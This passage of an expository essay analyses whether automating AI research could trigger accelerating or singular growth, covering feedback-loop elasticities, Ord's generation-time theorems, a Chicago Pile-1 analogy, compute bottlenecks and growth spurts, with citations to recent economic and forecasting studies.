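This also affects the narrow-window argument. With β at 0.5, any r between 0.8 and 1.2 keeps m between 0.9 and 1.1, the range that counted as a steady pace over ten doublings. With β at 0.2, the range of r that does this widens to 0.5 to 1.5. A forecaster who is quite unsure about r could therefore still expect a fairly steady pace if β is small. But for a given r, a small β requires a small λ, so large increases in research labour would do little to speed up discovery.

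### How loops combine

The step L = C × A assumes that a one per cent improvement in algorithms always provides one per cent more research labour, and that research needs only labour. Laboratories also need data and experiments, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general method. They connect inputs and outputs with arrows and give each arrow an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add. Progress accelerates without outside help if the total exceeds 1.

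In their basic model, existing algorithms affect how fast researchers find new ones, both directly and through a loop involving AI capability. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 per cent. The capability loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the total is 1.1. Jones's equation gives the same total when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, because its direct effect is 1 − β and its capability loop is λ.

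The total is the feedback exponent m under another name, except that it can change as AI improves. To connect it with measurements, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiments into a single index of research effort. Subtracting the direct effect from both sides of the condition, and dividing by what is left on the right, turns it into a product:

returns to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

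The returns to research are the same r as before. The other two factors cover the steps assumed in L = C × A.

The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which effort rises when AI becomes one per cent more capable. Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating it partly from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, an extra dollar should achieve about as much on AI researchers as on staff or experiments. In that case, one per cent more of an input raises effort by one per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. Suppose running AI researchers takes 20 per cent of the research budget, and a one per cent gain in capability is worth as much as 0.5 per cent more copies of the AI. Research effort then rises by 0.1 per cent. This response should grow as companies hand more work to AI, which is a reason to expect the feedback to strengthen.

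The response of capability to efficiency is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency should have the same effect as doubling training compute, so researchers can estimate this response from studies of how capability rises with compute. This works only if new methods help equally at every scale, but Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new methods have tended to help large training runs more.

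Capability has no natural unit, so neither response is very informative by itself. Changing the scale so that every percentage gain in capability doubled would double one response and halve the other, leaving their product unchanged. In the simple model that product is 1, so the condition is just r > 1. If the product is 0.5, r must exceed 2. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence that AI research would accelerate, unless the other factors are known too. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the full product, including r, is still below the threshold but rising.

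### Is full automation sufficient, or necessary?

In the case with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, AI does all the research and growth still fades, so full automation is not enough. The need for experiments can raise the required r further. Suppose research is fully automated, but AI labour accounts for only 40 per cent of research spending and experimental compute for the rest. If better algorithms add to the labour without making experiments cheaper, a one per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 0.4 per cent, and r would have to exceed 2.5.

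Full automation could make research much faster. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that within a few years it could run many millions. It guesses that the time for software to double in efficiency might fall from about six months to one or two months. But it also says the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of machine thought to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

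A larger workforce raises the constant k, but whether growth accelerates depends on m. If automation multiplies research labour by a hundred and λ is 0.6, discovery becomes about sixteen times faster. If β is 0.8, percentage growth then starts to fall. But if efficiency was doubling every year before automation, it would improve a millionfold in just under seven years before its percentage growth fell back to the old rate, provided it didn't reach a ceiling first. So even growth on the fading side of the threshold can be faster than most people would call moderate.

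Let s be AI's share of research effort, measured as the percentage by which research effort rises when AI labour rises by one per cent. People and experiments supply the rest. The exponent becomes m = 1 − β + λs, which exceeds 1 when s is greater than 1/r. This requires s to be above about 0.83 if r is 1.2, and above 0.5 if r is 2. If r is 0.75, the exponent stays below 1 even when AI supplies all research effort (s = 1). Full automation is therefore a poor test of whether research will accelerate.

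This calculation assumes that s stays constant however much AI labour a laboratory adds, which may be too optimistic. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, describe research as a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people. If the tasks cannot easily replace each other, progress depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". For example, suppose a project needs every task, and AI does nine tenths of them at no cost while people do the rest. The same staff can concentrate on the remaining tenth and finish ten times as many projects. After this one-time gain, more AI labour adds nothing, because the human tasks limit how many projects can be finished.

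*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* also describes a case where AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, so the effective workforce grows exponentially. Technology also grows exponentially for any β above 0. But this steady growth requires automation to continue at the same rate, and it ends when AI takes over the last task.

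The paper also gives an example in which growth goes to infinity although automation is never complete. The result depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks and how well AI labour can replace human labour.

### Money, chip design and chip production

A laboratory whose software loop is below the threshold on its own can still accelerate if its stock of chips grows. If the stock grows exponentially at a steady rate for outside reasons, efficiency settles into steady exponential growth too. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, efficiency doubles three times for every doubling of chips. The general ratio is λ/(β − λ), so it rises to twelve if β falls to 0.65. A loop below the threshold therefore multiplies outside growth without running away, and the steady pace it produces can be very fast.

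In reality, AI progress itself affects how many chips there are, both through the revenue it brings in and because AI can help to design better chips or to produce more of them. Aghion and colleagues' model of fully automated research contains a general version of the money loop. They write

dA/dt = K × A^(1−β)

where K is capital, including the machines that do the research. New ideas raise output, people invest part of the output in more machines, and the machines find more ideas. If β is below 1, output in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. That is the threshold the software loop would have with no duplication (λ = 1). Here investment enlarges the research workforce, where in the software loop better algorithms did.

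The paper contrasts this with fully automating the production of goods while ideas continue to improve at a steady rate. In that case, growth rates also rise without limit, but output stays finite at every date, whereas automated research makes output infinite in finite time.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why such results are common in economic models. Twice as many workers and machines can produce twice as much with the same technology. If more workers also find more ideas, doubling the workers and machines eventually more than doubles output. Investment can create AI workers in a way that it cannot create human ones. The review considers this a relatively strong argument because the same models account fairly well for past growth, though it acknowledges that good evidence for choosing between theories of growth is hard to get.

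In their review, the economists Trammell and Korinek argue that machines that can make more machines would dramatically raise economic growth even without automated research. They think automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. If they are right, economic growth could still be rapid even if the software feedback loop faded.

Even a quite weak money loop can matter. In the fading case, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, the combined loops cross the threshold if one per cent more capability brings in about 0.15 per cent more revenue. Applying the condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for economic loops gives this figure, assuming that capability rises in proportion to both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, that research labour rises in proportion to capability and the chips that run it, and that chip purchases rise in proportion to revenue.

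That sounds easy only because the assumptions are generous. One company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but all the AI companies together may not be able to. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors' expectations largely finance these companies. Funding may therefore arrive well before revenue, and a loss of confidence could cut it off while the models were still improving.

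*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several fields of research that help each other. Its general result is that growth accelerates when the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. This can happen even when no field would accelerate alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one per cent better software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent, and that one per cent better chips speed up chip research by 0.8 per cent and software research by 0.3 per cent. Either field alone has a feedback strength of 0.8, so its growth would fade. But if both improve by one per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, and both accelerate.

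Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI fully automated software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors, the simulation reached infinity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks if AI took over further tasks fast enough. This shows how much a little automation in other sectors can add, though the six-year figure is not a literal forecast.

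Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These odds are judgements supported by qualitative reasoning. Chip production, the loop rated most likely to sustain acceleration, also depends most on physical work. Companies can install new software on chips they already own, but a new chip design has to be manufactured, and more production may require new factories.

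Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower for a similar reason. Progress could therefore speed up when AI takes over software research, slow down for some years, and speed up again as chips and investment catch up. Forecasters may underestimate the chance of acceleration if they consider only software, or expect it too soon if they add all the loops together.

### Efficiency and intelligence

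In the simple model, a millionfold rise in A means that the same chips can run a million times as many AI researchers, each no cleverer than before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Good's argument was about machines that design cleverer machines, which the equation does not include.

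Forethought converts gains in ability into gains in efficiency. A new model counts as one doubling of efficiency if it raises AI's total research output as much as doubling the number of copies of the old model would. This keeps the equation usable, but it requires deciding how many ordinary researchers equal one better researcher. There may be a sensible answer for routine experiments. But if a problem needs one very good idea, a thousand competent researchers might never match an exceptional one, and then there would be no valid conversion rate.

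Improvements in what models can do have probably mattered more so far than reductions in the cost of running them. Forethought compares two successors to the language model GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mainly cheaper and faster to run, while GPT-4 could do more, and developers are generally much more enthusiastic about the second kind of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats the efficiency model as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that was more effective. This is reasonable if the rest of the model is right, but real progress could be slower than the model predicts because it leaves out experiments and other bottlenecks.

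Another problem with using historical data is that algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the compute needed to *train* a model to a given level, while L = C × A depends on the compute needed to *run* it. Forethought assumes that both improve at similar rates, but the rates can differ. For example, a company may use a better training method to build a larger model that is more capable but takes more compute to run. Its chips would then run fewer AI researchers, though each would be better.

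Finally, efficiency can accelerate while capability does not. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a hard ceiling on what models can do. Near that ceiling, each new algorithm would reach almost the same capability with less compute, so AI would rapidly get cheaper but not much more capable.

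## How the length of each cycle limits the speed

The growth equation assumes that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a new model has to go through training, testing and deployment before it can help build its successor, and until then research continues with the old one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord works out how this delay affects runaway growth.

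Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, for the time one trip round the loop takes. When it is very short, the continuous equation works well. For example, if a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which listeners hardly notice. Generation times in AI research vary widely. A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips, might take decades to design. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months. A scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, can be redesigned in seconds.

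### A fixed cycle

If m = 2 in the growth equation, and k and the starting efficiency are both 1, continuous feedback makes efficiency reach infinity after exactly one year. If the results of each year's research instead take effect only when the year ends, the gain is still A², but efficiency goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and just over three million. The sixth cycle takes it past ten trillion, so growth is still extremely fast, but efficiency remains finite.

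If every cycle takes a fixed time, growth can't be singular, meaning it can't reach infinity at a finite date, however steeply the gains increase. By any given date only a finite number of cycles have ended, and each has added a finite amount, so the total is finite. Ord gets the same result from an equation in which the pace of progress depends on the efficiency reached a fixed time earlier.

Growth can be super-exponential, meaning that its percentage rate keeps rising, even when the cycle length is fixed. In the example, every cycle takes a year, but the doubling time falls from twelve months in the first cycle to about one month in the fifth. Doubling time depends on both how long a cycle takes and how much it achieves. Ord shows that only shortening the cycles can produce a singularity, so a falling doubling time does not by itself mean that one is close.

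### Solomonoff's shrinking cycles

If cycles keep getting shorter, infinitely many of them can fit into a few years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He expected the halving time to drop to two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. With steady spending on more machines, his equations reached an "infinity point" about 11 years after that. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, and predicted growth of at least a hundredfold instead.

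Ord reduces the idea to a case like Yudkowsky's chip example, in which each doubling of chip speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year and the third half a year, and the total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

This requires factories far faster than any that exist, because by the twentieth doubling the artificial researchers have two minutes to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips.

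Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than a month. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and one and a half months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, when the speed in the original version becomes infinite, the chips are 64 times as fast as at the start. The table shows the results for longer minimums.

| Shortest possible cycle | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain | Yearly gain at the shortest cycle |
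|---|---|---|---|
| None | just under 4 | just under 4 | unlimited |
| One month | 4.3 | 5.1 | 4,096-fold |
| Six months | 7 | 12 | fourfold |
| One year | 11 | 21 | twofold |
| Two years (no shortening) | 20 | 40 | 1.4-fold |

Any minimum cycle length removes the infinity, but a minimum of one month delays the millionfold gain by only about a year. With a six-month minimum, chips would get four times faster every year, which is rapid but not drastically faster than the 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2. So a forecaster who uses this argument for a moderate pace has to defend a particular, fairly long minimum.

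Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. This is hard to dispute for chips but less obvious for software, because AI systems might find ways to shorten their own training, a possibility Forethought has explored. Ord expects these reductions to stop at some training time above zero, but he doesn't estimate what it would be.

### The two conditions for singular growth

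Chip speeds don't have to double with every generation for the infinity to appear. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that it is enough if the second generation of machines is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on. All the cycles together then take about 1.64 times as long as the first. If the later generations are only two, three, four times as fast, and so on, the total time grows without limit.

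Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Then A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite number.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who asked how a runner can cover infinitely many ever shorter stretches in a finite time. The proof is short. If the cycle times have no finite sum, only finitely many cycles end before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many cycles leave A below some limit. When both conditions hold, infinitely many cycles end by a finite date, and their gains raise A past every level before that date.

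Cycles can shrink towards zero and still fail the Zeno condition. This happens if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year, and so on. The third and fourth cycles together take more than half a year, as do the next four and the eight after that, so the total time grows without limit.

A process that fails one condition can't make up for it by exceeding the other. Ord compares two imaginary processes. In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, but A is still finite at every date. In the second, the nth cycle takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This process is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity by a finite date. Ord concludes that shrinking cycles drive singular growth and that the size of the gains hardly matters.

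But it also shows that the classification can mean little in practice. If both processes start at 1, the non-singular one reaches a number with 620 digits after four cycles, or about two years. The singular one takes a million cycles and more than thirteen years to reach 15, and it goes to infinity only after about a century. People living through either process would call the non-singular one an explosion. Ord accepts that his categories describe behaviour at infinity, and he hopes they are also useful for finite processes.

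### Between exponential and singular growth

Growth can accelerate for ever without a singularity even when feedback is continuous. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = A log A

where log is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by A shows that log A grows at a rate equal to itself, so log A grows exponentially. A is therefore the exponential of an exponential:

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

where A₀ is the starting value and must be above 1. A quantity of this kind squares itself at regular intervals. Starting from 10, it goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Exponential growth with the same first step would have reached only 10,000 by then.

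A gain of size dA takes dA/f(A) years, where f(A) is the speed of progress at level A. If f(A) = A², the climb from 1 to infinity takes one year. If f(A) = A log A, the total time is infinite, so A never reaches infinity. The growth equation holds the feedback exponent m constant, but A log A corresponds to m = 1 + 1/log A, which falls towards 1 as A grows but always exceeds it. This exponent is 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when A is a million.

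Ord suggests that AI research might follow this curve if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the total number grew, in proportion to its logarithm. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Without a minimum cycle length, only a narrow family of equations lies between exponential and singular growth, and ideas getting harder to find could easily push research out of it. Once the model includes a minimum cycle length, every equation that would have given singular growth gives super-exponential growth without a singularity, which makes such growth the normal case.

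How growth is classified can depend on the measure. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a program that gains the same number of rating points every year is improving linearly in rating but exponentially in strength. Taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, but it can't make an infinite quantity finite, so singular growth is still singular on a logarithmic scale.

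Some measures can become infinite without anything extreme happening, though. A machine's average time between failures becomes infinite when it stops failing, which only means that its reliability has reached 100 per cent. Ord makes the same point about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on a certain kind of computer work, but the system might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

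### From human speed to machine speed

Ord finds it plausible that progress will go through four phases. At first, people do the research, and efficiency grows exponentially at human speed. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the cycle, so growth accelerates. When the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Finally, efficiency levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

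Suppose that each cycle doubles efficiency, that the first takes a year, and that each is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If cycles had no minimum length, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. If they can't fall below six months, the acceleration lasts about five years, and efficiency then rises fourfold a year. If they can fall to one month, the acceleration lasts for 24 doublings. A millionfold gain takes only about 20 doublings, so with a ceiling at that level, the steady phase at machine speed would never happen. That phase occurs only if research reaches the shortest cycle before the ceiling.

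In the narrow-window argument, this replaces growth to infinity on the runaway side, which few people took literally, with fast but bounded growth. The machine-speed phase is also a difficulty for the argument because its pace is steady, which was supposed to require a coincidence.

Steady growth still depends on a coincidence, however. Ord gets steady growth at machine speed by assuming that every cycle multiplies efficiency by the same factor, which he calls plausible but doesn't derive. The factor should shrink if ideas get harder to find, and grow if a larger AI workforce achieves more in each cycle. It stays constant for ever only if these effects balance, which is also what m = 1 requires in the growth equation. A minimum cycle length prevents the acceleration that comes from ever shorter cycles, but leaves the other causes of acceleration in place. A rough balance may be enough over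 ten or twenty doublings, but that was already true without cycles.

A steady pace isn't necessarily a moderate one. Ord points out that AI could make research ten times faster without accelerating it any further, and each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If the human pace is a 2.5-fold improvement a year, the new pace would be about 9,500-fold a year. He thinks this would already bring many of the dangers of an explosion. His mathematics makes growth to infinity less likely, but he doesn't offer it as reassurance. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026), he said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but that he finds one credible and considers even a temporary acceleration dangerous.

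### What measurements over a limited range can show

Suppose a laboratory finds that m is 1.2 while efficiency rises from 1 to 1,000. If m stays at 1.2 and feedback is continuous, efficiency goes to infinity. If m drops to 1 when efficiency reaches 1,000, growth is exponential from then on. The data up to that point are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them could show which will happen. Similarly, a measured m of 0.8 doesn't rule out a later rise above 1.

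Ord concludes that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve. The conditions for singular growth concern every future cycle, and faster progress later can make up for a slow stretch now. Even rising growth rates don't prove that growth will be singular. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which accelerates for ever but is finite on every date.

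Ord still treats an estimate of m above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an estimate below 1 as evidence against one. He would also look at how m is changing, and at how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks that a computer can check. Even this information may not help much near the threshold, because small differences there lead to very different futures and measurements of intelligence are rough.

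The negative result most weakens claims about the eventual outcome. A recent measurement of m is a reasonable guide to whether research will speed up over the next three doublings, because that depends only on m over those doublings. The same measurement becomes unreliable when a forecaster applies it to efficiencies a million times higher.

### Fermi's pile and the delayed neutrons

Since 2008 Yudkowsky has used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how small a difference may determine whether feedback fades or grows rapidly. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team was stacking uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from each split that cause another one. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Fermi had calculated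 that the pile would reach 1 between its 56th and 57th layers, so adding one more layer, much like the others, would make the reaction grow instead of dying away.

The team took the factor to 1.0006 and stopped. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes at about 0.65 per cent. That margin exists because a small share of the neutrons are delayed. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave the atom at once, but the delayed ones come from the decay of the fragments, often seconds later. As long as the reaction needs the delayed neutrons to sustain itself, their delay limits how fast it can grow.

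Suppose, in round numbers, that a prompt neutron takes a thousandth of a second to cause the next split and a delayed one takes ten seconds. If 0.65 per cent are delayed, the average generation time is about 0.066 seconds, 66 times what it would be with prompt neutrons alone. At a factor of 1.0006, the reaction then doubles in a little over a minute, compared with about 1.2 seconds if all the neutrons were prompt. At a factor of 1.01, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the growth, and the doubling time falls to about a fifth of a second. Operators can push in a neutron-absorbing control rod within a minute, but they can't react in a fifth of a second.

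A working reactor is therefore a partial answer to the narrow-window argument. Very few arrangements of uranium and graphite have a multiplication factor of exactly 1, so a reactor is unlikely to have that value by chance. Power stations still hold the factor at 1 for months because operators and control systems keep correcting it, and delayed neutrons give them time to do so.

AI research also has slow and fast loops. New chips and pretraining are slow, like the delayed neutrons, and redesigned scaffolds are fast, like the prompt ones. If the fast loops could sustain an acceleration alone, the months it takes to train a new model would no longer limit the pace. Ord doubts they could, because they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. A fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would probably soon run out of improvements.

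AI differs from Fermi's pile in what sets the strength of the feedback. The pile's operators set the multiplication factor by adding layers and moving control rods, and it could stay the same while the number of neutrons rose enormously. Better AI can change how strongly AI feeds back into research. It can also shorten the delay, which companies are trying hard to achieve, whereas the share of delayed neutrons is a property of uranium. But a company can also weaken the loop by diverting its AI from research to paying customers, while the neutrons in the pile had no comparable alternative use.

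Fermi also knew about both kinds of neutrons before he built the pile, and he could predict the layer at which it would become critical. Nobody can yet calculate where the threshold lies for AI research, or how wide the margin beyond it would be.

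## What could stop an acceleration partway

Even after AI research crosses the threshold, the feedback exponent m can fall as AI improves. If m drops below 1, progress stops accelerating, and if progress also reaches a ceiling, it stops altogether.

Either event could leave AI well short of the best human minds (the second sense of "intermediate"), but only if it happened early. The level AI has reached when the acceleration stops therefore matters as much as whether it stops.

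*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training. The parameter β already covers diminishing returns, and generation time covers slow processes. The other two, limits on compute and data and tasks that are hard to automate, differ because they can leave the loop strong at first and weaken it later.

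### Too few experiments

AI research needs both thinking and experiments. Full automation would make thinking abundant while the supply of chips for running experiments stayed the same, so how far the acceleration goes depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. A farmer can often get the same harvest from less land by using more fertiliser, so land and fertiliser are partly substitutes. A taxi company with ten cars gains nothing from a hundredth driver, so cars and drivers are complements.

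The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily one input can replace another. When one input becomes one per cent cheaper relative to the other, a buyer who minimises costs uses σ per cent more of it relative to the other. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When they are complements, the scarce input limits total output however abundant the other becomes. If thinking and experiments are complements that start with equal weight, and the supply of experiments stays fixed, unlimited thinking can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

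| σ | Largest possible gain in research effort from unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | twofold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 0.9 | about 500-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought discusses the 30-fold case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs could speed up software progress only about 30 times. That cap would eventually end the acceleration, but if β is 0.5 and no work is duplicated, research running at the cap would return to its original percentage growth only after efficiency had improved about 900-fold. For the acceleration to stop early, σ would have to be much lower.

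In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. Their data are 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than in proportion to the change in relative price, compute and researchers are substitutes. This first model gives a σ of 2.58, which would remove the bottleneck and leave the usual condition, λ greater than β.

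The second model assumes that a useful experiment has to be near the size of the largest current training run, so the number of experiments a laboratory can run is its research compute divided by the compute of such a run. If both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more experiments than before. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments, and acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because if it were true, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

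The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes in advance the number of near-frontier experiments, which is the main quantity in the second model. It also fits badly with the estimate that about nine tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. The paper is more useful for identifying the disagreement, which is over whether experiments must grow along with the largest models.

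Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, as Chan and colleagues note, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones and might learn to do it better. Forethought points out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient. This helps if a laboratory can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed ability. If every test has to match the newest model, better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability but raise the ability each test requires in the same proportion, so the number of tests stays the same.

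In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose testing this directly. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The results could change the forecast. For the case where σ is exactly 1, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns to research by two thirds and brings all their estimates below the threshold. They don't expect experiments to settle the matter, partly because a test at the largest scale would cost as much as a frontier training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute,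 or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A fixed stock of chips could limit training as well as experiments. Researchers usually assume that a better algorithm improves small and large training runs by the same factor. If the gains instead depend on the size of the run, a laboratory that can't add chips could keep finding better algorithms and get little from them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed or reversed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, including the switch from an older network design, they made less than a tenfold difference.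 Adding estimates from other papers for the changes they couldn't test still left the total below a hundredfold.

They then trained models of different sizes to look for the missing gains. The Transformer, the network design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, the results account for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain comes from the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as compute grows.

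The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues also couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped the LSTM, and they didn't test data quality. But the small-scale result doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and it is enough to cast doubt on the idea that one multiplier applies at every size.

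Measured progress in efficiency can also depend on the baseline. If developers train the same recent kind of Transformer with more compute each year, its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. Part of what looks like a steady flow of discoveries may therefore be the result of growing computing budgets.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how limited compute could stop an acceleration. In it, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

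They also offer the reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because those were the runs they were planning. A company with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI assigned to improve itself on such a stock, would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that enough such methods exist to sustain an acceleration.

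### How a growth spurt stalls

An acceleration can also stall because AI improves only some parts of model-building. Cunningham and colleagues call such an acceleration a growth spurt, and their simplest example has two processes that are both necessary and whose compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AI can improve only the second process. A₁ stays at 100 while A₂ starts at 1, so almost all the cost is initially in the part AI can improve. The first doubling of A₂ takes a year, and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before.

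| A₂ rises from | Overall efficiency rises from | Time taken | Overall growth, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.99 to 1.96 | 12 months | 2.0-fold |
| 4 to 8 | 3.8 to 7.4 | 7.7 months | 2.8-fold |
| 16 to 32 | 14 to 24 | 4.9 months | 4.0-fold |
| 32 to 64 | 24 to 39 | 3.9 months | 4.3-fold |
| 128 to 256 | 56 to 72 | 2.5 months | 3.3-fold |
| 512 to 1,024 | 84 to 91 | 1.6 months | 1.9-fold |

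For more than three years, this looks like the start of an explosion. Then overall growth falls below its original rate, even though the second process is improving faster than ever. Overall efficiency can't pass 100 because the first process is no more efficient than it was at the start. The example even overstates the strength of the loop, since a real AI that had stopped improving overall would also stop getting better at speeding up the second process.

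How far an acceleration can raise efficiency depends on the share of resources used by work that AI can't improve. If that share is initially half, efficiency can at most double, whereas if it is one per cent, efficiency can rise up to a hundredfold. Some processes also have low limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boost in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and a smaller boost in designing new kinds of network. They cite a METR study that set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found easy improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, much sooner than human contributors' progress did. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak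 evidence of how far later systems would get.

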